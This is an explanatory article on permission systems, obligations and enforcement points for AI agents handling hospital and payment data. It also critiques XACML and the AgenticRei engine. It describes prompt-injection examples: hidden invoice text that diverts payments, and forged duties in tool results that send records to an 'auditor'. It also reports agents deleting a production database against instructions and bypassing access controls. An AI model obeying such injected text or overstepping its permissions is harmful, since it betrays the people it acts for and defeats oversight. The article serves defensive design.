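# Permission systems with obligations for AI agents acting on sensitive data

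## How permission systems decide, and what changes when an AI agent asks

Access control determines who may do what with which data in a computer system. A hospital, for example, uses it to keep billing clerks from reading psychiatric notes. The field developed around the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s, and for most of the time since then, requests for access came from a person at a screen or from a program whose steps a programmer had written in advance. An AI agent differs from both because it is a language model that works on a task by choosing and calling tools and receiving their results. It can read every record it has access to without anyone watching.

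### One request from start to finish

The *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, from the US standards institute NIST, uses the example of Nancy Smith, a nurse practitioner in a cardiology department who wants to view a heart patient's record. Smith is the principal, the record is the resource and viewing is the action. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity that receives authorizations and "thus the unit of accountability", which means that when something goes wrong, it should be possible to trace it to a principal.

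The system first authenticates Smith, checking that she is who she claims to be. It then determines whether she may see this particular record, a step called authorization. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), an industry standard for writing access policies, gives the usual names for the parts involved in authorization. A policy enforcement point intercepts Smith's request and sends it to a policy decision point, which evaluates the rules that apply. A policy information point supplies any missing facts, such as Smith's department or the type of record. The decision is Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no rule covers the request) or Indeterminate (the evaluation failed), and the enforcement point then opens the record or refuses access. Because the parts are separate, the hospital can change its rules without rewriting its records software.

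Under role-based access control, administrators attach permissions to roles, such as nurse or analyst, and assign people to those roles. Attribute-based access control checks characteristics of the requester, the resource and the surroundings at the time of each request. If a hospital wants nurses to open records only on the ward, and only after recent privacy training, it can add two attribute conditions to one rule. With roles alone, it would end up creating a new role for each combination, a problem NIST calls "role explosion".

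Permission systems are based on two old design principles. Least privilege means that every user and program holds only the permissions its job requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every protected object and doesn't reuse an earlier decision after the permissions it was based on have changed.

A bare yes or no leaves a good deal out, and researchers have long studied three additions:

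- An obligation is a duty that comes with access: a researcher may download a set of patient records and must delete them within thirty days. (A condition to meet beforehand, such as signing a data agreement, is a provision.)
- Ongoing authorization keeps checking during use: a support contractor can read a customer's account only while the support ticket stays open, and the session ends when someone closes the ticket.
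- Separation of duties divides a sensitive task: the clerk who enters a new supplier's bank details cannot also approve the first payment to that supplier.

Each of these assumes that the requester can carry out a duty, that someone can stop the requester halfway, or that two names in a log represent two independent judgments. All of these assumptions need checking when the requester is an AI agent.

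### How an agent uses a tool

A language model only produces text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that turns that text into action. The host, which is ordinary software around the model, gives the model a list of tool definitions. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its arguments, such as "read record, patient 4471, medications". The host runs the operation and returns the result, which becomes part of the model's input for the next call. The model therefore never accesses the database directly, and the software that carries out its calls can refuse them.

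Many hosts connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) describes the protocol as a consistent way to reach tools, data and backend services on behalf of users. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

A call to a protected service also needs a credential, commonly an access token. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2020), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, describes a token as a string that represents an authorization with a specific scope and duration. The client presents the token, and the service validates it and serves the request. How much protection the token provides depends on what its scope can express. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes a user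 who lets an agent send one summary to one person, Alice. The system issues a token that permits sending mail but doesn't limit the content or recipient, so the mail service can validate the token correctly and still deliver any message to anyone.

Two invented agents make the problem easier to see. A hospital's referral agent prepares letters to specialists from patient records. A company's payments agent pays supplier invoices. They hold these permissions:

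| | Referral agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acts for | The clinician who ordered the referral | The accounts department |
| May read | The record of the patient on the referral order; the directory of specialists | The invoice mailbox; purchase orders and delivery records; the list of approved suppliers and their bank details |
| May write | Draft letters in the referral folder | Payment orders in the banking system |
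| May send | A letter the clinician has signed, to the specialist on the order | Payments of up to $10,000 to approved suppliers; larger ones once a finance manager approves |
| May hand on | Test results, to a second agent that summarises them | Invoices, to a second agent that matches them with purchase orders |
| May not | Change the record or open another patient's | Add a supplier or change bank details |

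### An instruction in a prompt is not an enforced rule

The easiest way to impose such a list is to type it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt tells a routing agent never to share personal data, and the rule is enforced only by the model it applies to. This is a soft mechanism, because it relies on a model's behaviour, which varies. A hard mechanism is deterministic, so the same forbidden request fails every time. In another case, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Baracaldo attributes the loss to the use of a soft mechanism where a hard one existed.

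Agents can misbehave even when no one is attacking them, and deliberate attacks add to the risk. Baracaldo lists cases in which an error as minor as a missing file led agents to carry out unauthorized reconnaissance or bypass access controls, and others in which a model tried to complete its task regardless of the consequences.

Baracaldo is still happy to include rules in prompts as guidance, because an agent that has them there may plan better. Some policies also have no exact definition. Nobody can write a deterministic test for flattery, for example, so a soft mechanism is the best available. But software can enforce "Do not open another patient's record" by comparing two patient numbers, and there is no good reason to leave that comparison to a language model. NIST made a similar distinction years earlier between policies in human language and the digital rules that a machine enforces,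 with a translation step between them. Putting a policy in a prompt skips that step.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference enforcement makes. The researchers gave four language models 71 tasks on mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, systems that companies use to track work and support requests. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change went through. Agents failed in 63.3% of trials with no data-handling rules and in 57.6% with six explicit rules in the prompt. When the researchers kept the prompt and added a proxy that checked each tool call and filtered what the tool returned, agents failed in 0.2% of trials.

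The prompt rules mostly kept agents from repeating secrets they had already read. Exact disclosures in final answers fell from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules.

With the proxy, task fulfilment fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. Some of that drop was intended, since twelve of the 71 tasks asked for something the policy denied or held for an outside decision. But on the 54 tasks where the policy allowed the work and trimmed the data, fulfilment was still only 71.7%. The gain also needs to be discounted somewhat, because Redpanda Data, the researchers' employer, was testing its own design on tasks chosen so that the policy would matter. When Millstone and colleagues gave each family of related tasks equal weight, failures fell by 41.2 percentage points, less than the raw figures suggest. The models tested, including GPT-5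 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, have newer successors that may follow prompt rules more faithfully, but a model governed only by prompt rules still reads the sensitive data, however well it follows them.

The natural place for a hard rule, then, is the tool call. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts the enforcement point there, so an agent with lawful access to data can still be refused when it tries to place an order or move funds. In this design, the policy engine receives the caller's identity, the record of who delegated the task, the value of the action, and whether the instruction came from the principal or from something the agent retrieved. The engine can permit the call, deny it, or send it to a person for review, and it records every decision. For the payments agent, a $40,000 invoice would go to review.

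### What the older designs took for granted

NIST's guide notes that the party making a request "is most often assumed to be a human", but it also allows for autonomous software acting for a person or organization that has its own authority. An AI agent can meet that condition and still behave differently from the users these systems were built for.

First, an AI agent chooses its own steps towards the user's goal and adjusts them as results come in, so whoever grants its permissions does so before the plan exists. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for one report. In the first, the agent processes approved records locally, while in the second it retrieves a broader dataset and sends it to a hosted analysis service. Both produce an adequate report, but the hosted plan may need every permission it uses, so an administrator could not reduce those permissions without changing the plan. Least privilege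 therefore has to apply earlier, when the agent chooses a plan. In their notation, among the plans π that reach the goal well enough, the agent should look for one whose required permissions A(π) fall within the permissions G it currently holds, or A(π) ⊆ G. If it finds none, the system can request a wider grant, propose a reduced result or ask the user for clarification. The referral agent faces the same choice when deciding whether to retrieve ten years of test results and use an outside summarising service.

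An agent may also treat text in the data it reads as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Suppose an invoice includes a line in white type saying that the supplier's account has changed and the payment should go to a new one. A clerk would not see the line, but the payments agent would read it. If the enforcement point compares the destination with the supplier list, it will block the payment. But the hidden line could instead ask the agent to skip the match with the purchase order and pay an approved supplier $9,500 for goods that never came. The credential is valid, the supplier is on the list and the amount is under the limit, so those checks would not stop the payment. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a way around authorization because the agent acts on untrusted content with the authority of the person it is working for.

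Keeping outside text away from the agent would solve this, but the payments agent needs to read invoices to pay them. Zhou and Zhang propose separating what a source may inform from what it may authorize. If the user has permitted a message to the contact at a partner firm, a trusted directory can identify that contact as Alice. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well, following it would be a new disclosure, which the document cannot authorize even if it is relevant to the task. Restricting the format of the text does not replace this separation. Even if a source can answer only "yes" or "no" on whether a draft is approved for release, a "yes" can still lead to the release of a confidential draft.

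Finally, an agent hands work to other agents. Surapani and colleagues count five layers of principal in a typical system: the human user, the organization that runs the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tools. Even one hand-off complicates permission decisions. Under the survey's analysis, the referral agent's permission to read a patient's test results does not determine whether it may share them with the agent that summarises them. Zhou and Zhang want a separate decision at each of these boundaries. A sub-agent can also keep working after the main agent has changed its plan. And if the finished letter contains another patient's results, the hospital has to work out which principal to hold accountable: the clinician who signed it, the agent that drafted it, or the agent that wrote the summary.

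## Duties attached to a permission: the XACML standard

XACML, the policy language with the enforcement and decision points described above, has a built-in way to attach duties to a permission. The decision point can return Permit with a list of obligations, which the enforcement point must then carry out. Version 3.0 is the published standard, and OASIS's *XACML v4.0* is still a draft.

In an example from OASIS, the policy lets a patient's primary care physician write in the patient's medical record, "provided an email is sent to the patient". The policy file represents this condition as an obligation with an identifier, a FulfillOn setting that ties it to a Permit, and the values needed to carry it out, which are the patient's address (taken from the record) and the text of the message.

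The word "obligation" has a narrower meaning in XACML than in most of the research. An obligation is an operation for the enforcement point to perform, so it never falls directly on the requester. It can also accompany a refusal. For example, a policy can deny a request and require an alert to the privacy office.

OASIS defines no standard obligations. The policy's writer and the enforcement point's developer have to agree on what an "email" obligation means, and whether handing the message to a mail server is enough to fulfill it. In 2012, a student raised an email case on OASIS's mailing list for XACML users, and someone replied in the thread *XACML 3.0 Obligations* that defining its meaning was up to the student.

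A policy can also attach advice, which is written much like an obligation but which the enforcement point may ignore. "Newer blood results are due tomorrow" would be suitable as advice, but anything the hospital needs done should be an obligation.

### When the enforcement point cannot carry out a duty

Suppose the mail server is down. An enforcement point may act on a Permit only if it "understands and it can and will discharge" the obligations, so the doctor's update has to wait. Other cases depend on which of three types of enforcement point the hospital has installed:

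| Situation | Base | Deny-biased | Permit-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit, but a duty is impossible | Refuses | Refuses | Opens |
| Deny, but a duty is impossible | Unclear | Refuses | Opens |
| No rule applies, or the evaluation fails | Undefined | Refuses | Opens |

The permit-biased column follows the literal wording of the rules for that type of enforcement point. Under that wording, if a policy refuses a request and requires an alert, but the alert service is down, the enforcement point grants access to the record. This conflicts with a general statement elsewhere in the standard that a conforming enforcement point denies access unless it can discharge every obligation.

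The type of enforcement point matters even in OASIS's example. The policy marks the patient's email address as required. If the record contains no address, the decision point cannot fill in the obligation, and the whole policy evaluates to Indeterminate. A deny-biased enforcement point then stops a doctor from updating the record, while a permit-biased one allows the update and notifies nobody. For an agent that works unattended, deny-biased is the only sensible setting, though the hospital should expect some odd refusals.

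The decision point receives no feedback on what happens after it issues a decision. As one participant in *XACML 3.0 Obligations* pointed out, when an enforcement point refuses access because it can't comply with an obligation, the decision is still Permit with obligations, and the decision point cannot detect the refusal. Evidence that someone fulfilled an obligation has to come from another source.

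### Which duties survive when policies combine

A hospital usually has several policies that apply to one request. XACML nests rules inside policies and policies inside policy sets, and a combining algorithm turns their results into one decision. An obligation moves up a level only if the result at its current level matches the decision the obligation is tied to.

Suppose a hospital's referral policy permits the release of a summary and attaches a duty to log it. The consent policy denies the release because the patient has objected, and attaches a duty to tell the privacy office. Under the deny-overrides algorithm, a single Deny makes the overall decision Deny. The system must then tell the privacy office, but it drops the logging duty because that duty was attached to the Permit. If the hospital wants a log of refused requests, it has to attach a second logging duty to Deny. It should do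 this when agents make the requests, because a run of strange refused requests may be the first sign of a prompt injection.

The order of evaluation can also change the result. Under permit-overrides, one Permit is enough, so the decision point can stop when it finds one, and policies it hasn't evaluated contribute no duties. For example, a general treatment policy might permit the release with a log entry, while a stricter referral policy permits it with a log entry, a notice and a deletion date. The same request could return one duty or three, depending on which policy the decision point evaluated first. OASIS recommends an ordered algorithm when such variation is unacceptable. Deny-overrides is safer still for this purpose, because the decision point must evaluate every policy to rule out a Deny and therefore collects the duties of every policy that permits.

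This procedure does not compare the duties with one another. If one policy requires deletion after 30 days and another requires the hospital to keep the same copy for six years, the enforcement point receives both duties. It can't discharge both, so it refuses access unless it is permit-biased.

### The referral agent releases a summary

The hospital lets its referral agent release a summary of a patient's record into the referral folder. For each release, it requires a log entry, a notice to the patient's physician within 24 hours, and deletion of the copy after 30 days.

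The agent produces a tool call, "release summary, patient 4471". The enforcement point holds the call and asks the decision point, which confirms that patient 4471 is on the referral order and returns Permit with three obligations:

- Log: the agent, the clinician it acts for, the patient number and the time.
- Notify: the physician's address and a deadline of 24 hours.
- Delete: the location of the copy and a date 30 days ahead.

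In OASIS's description of the data flow, the enforcement point fulfils its obligations and then opens the resource. That works for the log entry. It also works for the notice, since a message sent immediately meets a 24-hour deadline. (If the release then fails, the physician has received news of something that never happened, so the enforcement point should also record the outcome.)

The enforcement point can't delete the copy in advance, because the copy doesn't exist yet. It can only schedule a deletion job and commit to running it, which is presumably what "will discharge" means for a duty due in a month. The standard has no procedure for tracking the deadline, and the 30 days is a value whose meaning the two sides agreed on.

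Someone also has to decide what counts as the copy. If the agent reads the summary, the text enters its context (the material the model works from) and probably the host's transcript of the session. A job that deletes only the copy in the folder misses both. If the log records the full tool result, it also preserves the text that the hospital meant to delete in a month. Logging a patient number and a digital fingerprint of the document would be enough.

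### Before the decision or after it

XACML blurs a distinction that researchers had drawn, because it fulfills obligations before it opens the record. *Provisions and Obligations in Policy Management and Security Applications* (Bettini, Jajodia and colleagues, 2002) uses "provision" for what the user or the system must do before a decision and "obligation" for what either must do after it. In the paper's example, registering with a lender before applying for a loan is a provision, and repaying the loan on schedule once it has been approved is an obligation. By these definitions, the email to the patient is closer to a provision that the system performs itself.

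If a requester has not met a provision, the system can tell it what to do and let it try again instead of refusing outright. An obligation comes due after permission is granted, so a borrower who misses one already has the money.

Bettini and colleagues also show how a system can choose between different sets of duties that lead to the same permission. They attach a formula to each policy rule and combine the formulas of all the rules behind a decision, which gives a list of alternatives. For the referral agent, the result might be:

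(confirm ∧ log) ∨ (log ∧ notify ∧ delete)

Either the clinician confirms the release in advance and the system logs it, or the system logs the release, notifies the physician and deletes the copy later. An administrator gives each item a weight, with lower weights for preferable items, and the system picks the alternative with the lowest total. If confirmation weighs 6, logging 1, notice 2 and deletion 3, the totals are 7 and 6, so the system chooses the second alternative. The total excludes provisions that someone has already satisfied. If the clinician confirmed the release this morning, the first alternative's total falls to 1, and the system chooses it instead.

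In the paper, "preferable" mostly means easier for the user. For instance, a confirmation email may rank ahead of registering at a site. Ease is the wrong measure for an AI agent, since it can effortlessly write a sentence agreeing to any duty. A better set of weights would heavily penalize every duty that depends on the agent still running later. The system would then favor provisions, which require the work to be done before the hospital releases the record.

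If a user breaks a promise, Bettini and colleagues want the system to respond with "compensating actions". It might impose more burdensome duties, inform the authorities or lower the user's reliability rating, which they compare to an American credit rating. A credit rating works because the borrower will want another loan under the same name. But a host can start a new copy of the referral agent for every letter, so the rating would have to belong to whoever runs the agent.

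### What the monitor can see

To respond to a broken promise, the system has to find out about it. Hilty, Basin and Pretschner, in *On Obligations* (2005), built a formal model around this problem. Their policies consist of rules of this form:

authorize(s, d) ⇒ p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₘ ∧ o₁ ∧ … ∧ oₙ

If the monitor authorizes requester s to access data d, then all the provisions p and all the obligations o must hold. Provisions concern the past or present, and obligations concern the future. With time counted in days, the referral agent's deletion duty would be F≤30 delete, meaning "delete at some point within 30 days". The requester violates it only if the deadline passes without deletion, because until then it may still comply. Hilty and colleagues leave out duties with no deadline, on the grounds that people set one in practice. Nobody could prove that a requester had broken a duty with no deadline,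 because it could always still comply later.

They classify obligations by whether they have a time limit and by whether the monitor can observe them. The monitor can observe its own state and actions, and any message that it sends or receives. Their examples include these:

| | The monitor can observe it | The monitor cannot observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Within a time limit | The monitor notifies the data's owner within x days | The requester deletes the data within x days |
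| With no end date | The requester asks for a fresh copy at least every x days | The requester uses the data only for statistics |

Whether an act is observable can depend on who performs it. A notice to the owner, for example, is observable if the monitor sends it but not if the requester does.

A hospital can more easily observe whether an AI agent fulfills these duties than whether a person does. A human researcher can telephone the physician or copy a file onto a memory stick without going through the hospital's enforcement point. An agent can act only through tool calls, so if the enforcement point sits in front of every tool, any notice the agent sends has to pass through it. Deletion is also easier to check if the hospital runs the host and can wipe the session itself. If the model runs on another company's servers, the summary's text goes there as part of the model's input, and the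 hospital again has to rely on a promise that it will be deleted.

When a monitor cannot observe whether a duty is fulfilled, Hilty and colleagues suggest replacing that duty with others the monitor can check. In their example, government agency A gives a citizen's data to agency B, which must delete it within 90 days. Before the release, B must accept a possible audit and a penalty. On day 90, A may ask an outside auditor to check. The auditor reports a day later, and A penalizes B if the data is still there. Alternatively, B could have to provide evidence without being asked, or A could release the data only inside software that restricts its use, although the paper acknowledges that anyone can re-record the software's output.

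The new duties are weaker than the old one because B can now keep the data if it accepts the risk of a penalty. If A audits only at random, success depends on whether the penalty deters B, and Hilty and colleagues leave that question open. An AI agent has no money or career to lose, so its operator should accept the audit and the penalty.

### Why blocking cannot make something happen

An enforcement point in front of every tool may not be able to force the agent to do its duty. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyzes monitors that can only watch a system's steps and stop the system before a bad one. Such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens.

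The monitor has access only to the steps so far. Because the run might end at any moment, the monitor has to stop it if those steps are unacceptable, even if a later step would have put things right. Any run that breaks the rule must also do so at an identifiable point, after finitely many steps. "Never send a message after reading a file" meets these conditions, because a run breaks the rule when it sends the forbidden message. "The physician eventually receives a notice" does not meet them, because however long the agent has gone without sending the notice, it might send it next. There is therefore never a point at which the monitor should stop the agent, and doing so would only guarantee that the agent never sends the notice.

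Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's payment. The monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except deliver the service, but it cannot stop the seller from doing nothing. Similarly, after the release, the enforcement point could refuse every tool call from the referral agent except the notice to the physician. If the agent then ends its session, the physician never receives the notice.

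A monitor enforces a rule by preventing the step that would break it. A 24-hour deadline defines when the rule is broken, but the monitor can't keep the deadline from passing, because stopping a program doesn't stop time, as Schneider points out about rules with real-time limits. The monitor can enforce a limit that counts the agent's steps instead of hours. For example, it can enforce "notify within ten tool calls" by refusing the eleventh call until the notice has gone out.

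*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe. For example, a monitor can control a tool call but can only observe a tick of the clock. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a policy to be enforceable in that setting, and its theory can handle timing rules.

A policy writer can tell whether blocking can enforce a rule by asking which event would break it. "Notify the physician within 24 hours" is broken when the deadline passes without a notice, and the enforcement point can't block the passage of time. Only another release can break "Release nothing more to this agent while a notice is overdue", and the enforcement point can withhold that release. The second rule doesn't ensure that the physician is notified, but it limits the damage to the summaries that the agent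 obtained before the deadline passed.

Unlike Schneider's monitor, XACML's enforcement point can act as well as block. If it sends the notice itself, it doesn't have to force anyone else to send it. Hilty and colleagues treat such duties as the easy case because you can build the monitor to perform them and then trust it. The guarantee depends on the monitor's code being correct, but the hospital can test that code.

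### Permission to do one's duty

When a duty falls on the requester, they may need a separate permission to perform it. Irwin, Yu and Winsborough addressed this in *On the Modeling and Analysis of Obligations* (2006) by defining a system's secure states in terms of accountability. In an accountable state, everyone who tries to meet their duties will have the permissions they need when the time comes, as long as everyone else meets theirs. A user who then fails to perform a duty can't blame a missing permission.

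The referral agent fails this test because it has no permission to message the patient's physician or to delete anything. If a policy permits the release and gives the agent both duties, the agent will be unable to fulfill either one, through no fault of its own.

Accountability is harder to check when performing one duty changes the permissions needed for another. Suppose an administrator has to close the referral folder and the agent has to delete its copy from that folder, both by day 30. Both succeed if the agent goes first, but if the administrator does, the agent can no longer reach the copy.

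Irwin and colleagues studied the complexity of checking accountability under different assumptions about the system. If permissions stay fixed, the system can check each duty separately. If duties change permissions and can happen in any order, a check that tries every order has n! cases for n duties, which is over 3.6 million for ten. The hospital can avoid this problem by closing the folder on day 31.

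The system's half of the contract also limits what administrators can safely do. If the hospital suspends a misbehaving agent, the agent loses the permissions it needs for its outstanding duties. The hospital should still suspend the agent, but someone else then has to take over those duties.

### Sorting duties by who performs them

Accountability doesn't guarantee that users do what they promised. Irwin, Yu and Winsborough (2008), in *Assigning Responsibility for Failed Obligations*, write that duties assigned to individual users are often unenforceable, so it is essential to determine accurately who was at fault. Pontual (2011), in *Practical User Obligation Systems That Affect and Depend on Authorizations*, observes that most earlier research focused on writing policies and on enforcing the duties that systems perform. It matters even more who performs a duty when the requester is an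 AI agent.

Logging, redacting and notifying are the duties that suit an agent best, because the enforcement point carries them out even if the agent crashes, forgets or follows a malicious instruction. Redaction has to happen before the tool returns its result, because removing a name after the agent has read it is too late. The proxy that Millstone and colleagues tested filtered results at this point.

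The enforcement point can record only the information it has, though. If the request identifies the requester only as "referral agent", the log won't show which clinician ordered the work. Volume is also a problem, because an agent that prepares 400 referrals in a morning generates 400 notices, and physicians will soon stop reading them.

XACML delivers obligations to the enforcement point, so the agent that requested access learns of a duty only if something passes it on as text. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which this text arrives with the tool's result, and a separate component tracks the deadline and escalates if the agent misses it. Without such a component, the duty would be another case of what Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. Sending duties in tool results also means that they reach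 the agent by the same route as a prompt injection. An agent that ignores all instructions in tool results will ignore its duties, while one that follows them may also obey a forged duty to send a copy of the record to an "auditor".

An agent may also fail to carry out a duty that falls due later. A nurse who promises to call a physician tomorrow will still be around tomorrow, but the referral agent's session may last four minutes. A new session has no record of the promise unless the host stored it outside the model. Even within one long session, the host may summarize older text to make room, and the summary can easily omit a deletion date.

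The host can avoid both problems by storing each duty in a database, along with its deadline and the permission it requires, and starting an agent when the duty falls due. But an ordinary scheduled job could usually do the work instead. It makes sense to give a duty to the agent only when it takes judgment, such as explaining why an invoice didn't match its purchase order. For the payments agent, the enforcement point can refuse further payments to the supplier until the agent files an explanation. It can check that an explanation exists, but a person may still have to judge whether it is adequate.

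The specialist who receives the referral letter is a third party who may also have duties, such as not passing it on. The hospital's enforcement point has no control over the specialist, so something else must make those duties binding, such as a law or the specialist's own commitment. The agent can't make that commitment on the specialist's behalf. The hospital can make the commitment a provision, so that the enforcement point releases letters only to specialists who have already signed an agreement. Compliance may still be hard to verify because, as Hilty and colleagues note, a monitor may be unable to audit everyone who could have received the data.

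A second AI agent can also be a third party. If it summarises test results on another company's system, only the hospital's enforcement point applies the 30-day limit, unless someone sends the limit with the data and the other company agrees to honour it.

The safest arrangement for the summary of patient 4471 gives the referral agent no duties. The enforcement point writes the log entry and sends the notice before the release. The storage system deletes the copy from the folder on day 30, and the host clears the session and its transcript. If the deletion is not on record on day 31, a records clerk with permission to delete the file gets an alert.

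## AgenticRei: a policy engine that gives agents duties

AgenticRei, a prototype that Joshi and colleagues described in June 2026, gives duties to the agent itself. They built it on Rei, an older policy language based on deontic logic, the logic of permission, prohibition and duty. The engine runs outside the language model, and the model has no part in the engine's decisions.

### From a tool call to a decision

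Suppose the referral agent asks to read a patient's test result. In AgenticRei's first step, called extraction, the enforcement point intercepts the call and reduces it to a subject (the referral agent), an action (read) and a resource (the test result). The agent framework has already checked the call's format, so the extractor works from structured fields instead of interpreting the model's prose. It also collects any credentials that came with the request, such as proof of a manager's approval, and discards those from issuers that aren't trusted under the policy. Messages between agents go through the same steps.

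The engine then evaluates the request against its rules and returns Permit, Prohibit or Default-Deny. Default-Deny covers any request that no rule permits and every internal failure, such as a timeout. AgenticRei is deny-biased in XACML's terms.

Finally, the software applies the decision. If the decision is Permit, it runs the call and appends the text of any duties to the tool's result. Otherwise, it blocks the call and sends the agent a message describing the violation. Each log entry includes the rule that matched and a digital fingerprint of the policy, so an auditor can tell which version of the rules was in force. The log records the names of attributes but not their values, which helps keep patient data out of it but means an auditor can't reproduce a decision from the log alone.

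### Four kinds of rule

A permission allows an action and a prohibition forbids it. Prohibitions are useful even when the engine denies everything by default, because they block actions that a broader permission would allow.

AgenticRei attaches obligations to permissions. In one of the paper's examples, an agent may install software on a company machine but must then notify the chief information security officer (CISO). Rei's keyword for this attachment is "provision", which Bettini and colleagues use instead for a condition that someone must meet beforehand.

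A dispensation releases someone from an obligation in stated circumstances, without permitting anything new. A hospital could use one to waive the notice about a released summary when the physician who would be notified also ordered the referral. That would spare physicians many of the 400 notices in a busy morning.

Rules from different authorities can conflict. In another example, a company forbids all exports of regulated data, while a second rule permits them for an agent with a waiver from the compliance authority. A priority rule ranks the permission above the ban. The policy also identifies the authority whose waivers count, so a credential from anyone else has no effect, even if it describes the holder as a compliance officer.

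XACML's combining algorithms apply to a whole set of policies, while a priority rule settles one conflict between two named rules. Priority rules are more precise, but someone has to foresee each conflict. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Rei lacks a tool for finding conflicts before a policy goes live.

The AgenticRei paper also says that engines with flat lists of rules can't express the export policy, which is an overstatement. The documentation for Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, describes prohibitions with an "unless" clause. An administrator could get the same result by forbidding exports of regulated data unless the request carries a waiver from the named authority, then adding a matching permission. But in Cedar a prohibition always overrides a permission, so whoever owns the prohibition has to write the exception into it. This matters little in a hospital with one policy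 team, but more when several organizations write rules for the same data.

### One rule for every kind of health record

AgenticRei can also apply a rule to a whole class of records. For example, a hospital can declare that pediatric oncology records are a kind of health record, and that health records are a kind of protected health information. One rule against agents reading protected health information then covers all of them. If the hospital later adds genetic test results to the hierarchy, the rule covers them without any change.

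A Cedar policy can also cover every resource in a group, including those added later, although Joshi and colleagues contrast AgenticRei with Cedar because they think a Cedar policy's author has to list each record type. In both systems, someone has to declare where a new record type belongs. Until then, the prohibition doesn't cover it, and only default denial protects it from agents.

In AgenticRei, extending the hierarchy is itself the policy update, which saves work but also lets anyone who can reclassify a record change what the policy protects. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, tested this danger on a model of an agreement for sharing trade documents. They made 90 separate edits and evaluated 344,512 possible requests before and after each one. Six of the edits only moved a field to a less sensitive class. Moving a name from the most sensitive class to the least sensitive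 let through 80 requests that the model had denied, and the duty to anonymize no longer applied to that name. A checker that compared the old and new policy text missed all six edits because the text was identical.

This gets worse if agents draft the classifications, because the data they read may contain a prompt injection. A hospital that uses a class hierarchy should therefore require the same human approval for reclassifying a record as for rewriting a rule.

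### A payment, an approval and a report

The paper's longest example concerns what Joshi and colleagues call "authority creep". A bank starts an agent under strict confirmation requirements and relaxes them bit by bit, until the agent is moving large sums under controls meant for a cautious pilot. (US guidance on bank models leaves such agents out of its scope, so the bank has to set the limits itself.)

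The policy prohibits a payments agent from making a high-value payment on its own. If the agent presents an approval from the treasury authority named in the policy, a permission applies and overrides the prohibition. That permission carries a duty to file a Currency Transaction Report with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, within 15 days. If the counterparty is an "exempt person" under the reporting rules, a dispensation waives this duty without affecting the payment. The paper's text also calls the treasury approval a dispensation, although it works through a permission and a priority rule.

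Taken literally, the printed rules give these results, assuming that $250,000 is high-value and $500 is not:

| Payment | Decision | Report to FinCEN |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000, no approval | Refuse | None |
| $250,000, treasury approval | Permit | Due within 15 days |
| $250,000, treasury approval, exempt counterparty | Permit | Waived |
| $500, no approval | Refuse by default | None |
| $500, treasury approval | Permit | Due within 15 days |

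The results for $500 are odd because the permission requires treasury approval regardless of the payment's size. A real bank would need another rule for routine payments.

The printed policy doesn't contain a dollar threshold either. The extractor labels a payment as high-value before the engine evaluates it, so the figure must come from the extractor's code or settings. Joshi and colleagues' claim that nobody can raise the threshold without an auditable policy change is therefore true only if the bank puts the figure in the policy.

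The example also doesn't match US law. Under the Bank Secrecy Act's rules, a financial institution files a Currency Transaction Report for a transaction in coins or banknotes above a threshold, long set at $10,000. A $250,000 bank transfer involves no cash, so it doesn't require this report, whoever approves it. The paper's text mentions a reporting threshold, but its printed rules don't check for cash or an amount. They would generate reports on ordinary transfers and miss a $12,000 cash withdrawal that the bank permitted under a separate rule for routine transactions.

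A bank could fix this by attaching the duty to every permission that can involve cash, with conditions for cash and the amount. Joshi and colleagues describe their financial vocabulary as illustrative, so the mistake isn't a flaw in the engine. But the engine would enforce the wrong rule as reliably as the right one, so someone who knows the law has to check the policy.

### Fast decisions and untested duties

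In preliminary measurements on one machine, AgenticRei took less than 10 milliseconds per decision, including looking up any duties. The query itself took under a millisecond, and communication between programs accounted for the rest. At that speed, a task with fifty tool calls would take at most half a second longer.

The prototype only simulates credential checks. It compares the issuer's name with the names the policy trusts, but doesn't verify a cryptographic signature. In the payments example, anyone who could put the treasury's name on a credential could release the money. Joshi and colleagues are still working on signature checks and on connecting the prototype to production agent software. They don't test whether agents fulfill their duties.

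AgenticRei guarantees only that it issues the duty. The engine registers each duty before the agent receives the tool's result, whatever the agent does next. Fulfilling the duty is up to the agent, and the only backstop is the ObligationManager, the component that tracks deadlines. Joshi and colleagues point out that organizations and legal systems normally handle duties this way, with deadlines and later audits. But by the time the alert arrives, the agent has already installed the software or sent the money. The policy should also state the deadline more formally, since the printed rules mention the 15 days only in a free-text comment.

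The system also needs evidence that someone carried out the duty. Joshi and colleagues propose digitally signed receipts. The CISO's system would confirm that a notice arrived, and FinCEN would confirm a filing. An auditor could then list every duty from the past month with its deadline and receipt. A receipt is much better evidence than the agent's own statement that it sent the notice, but requiring one doesn't ensure that the agent sends the notice.

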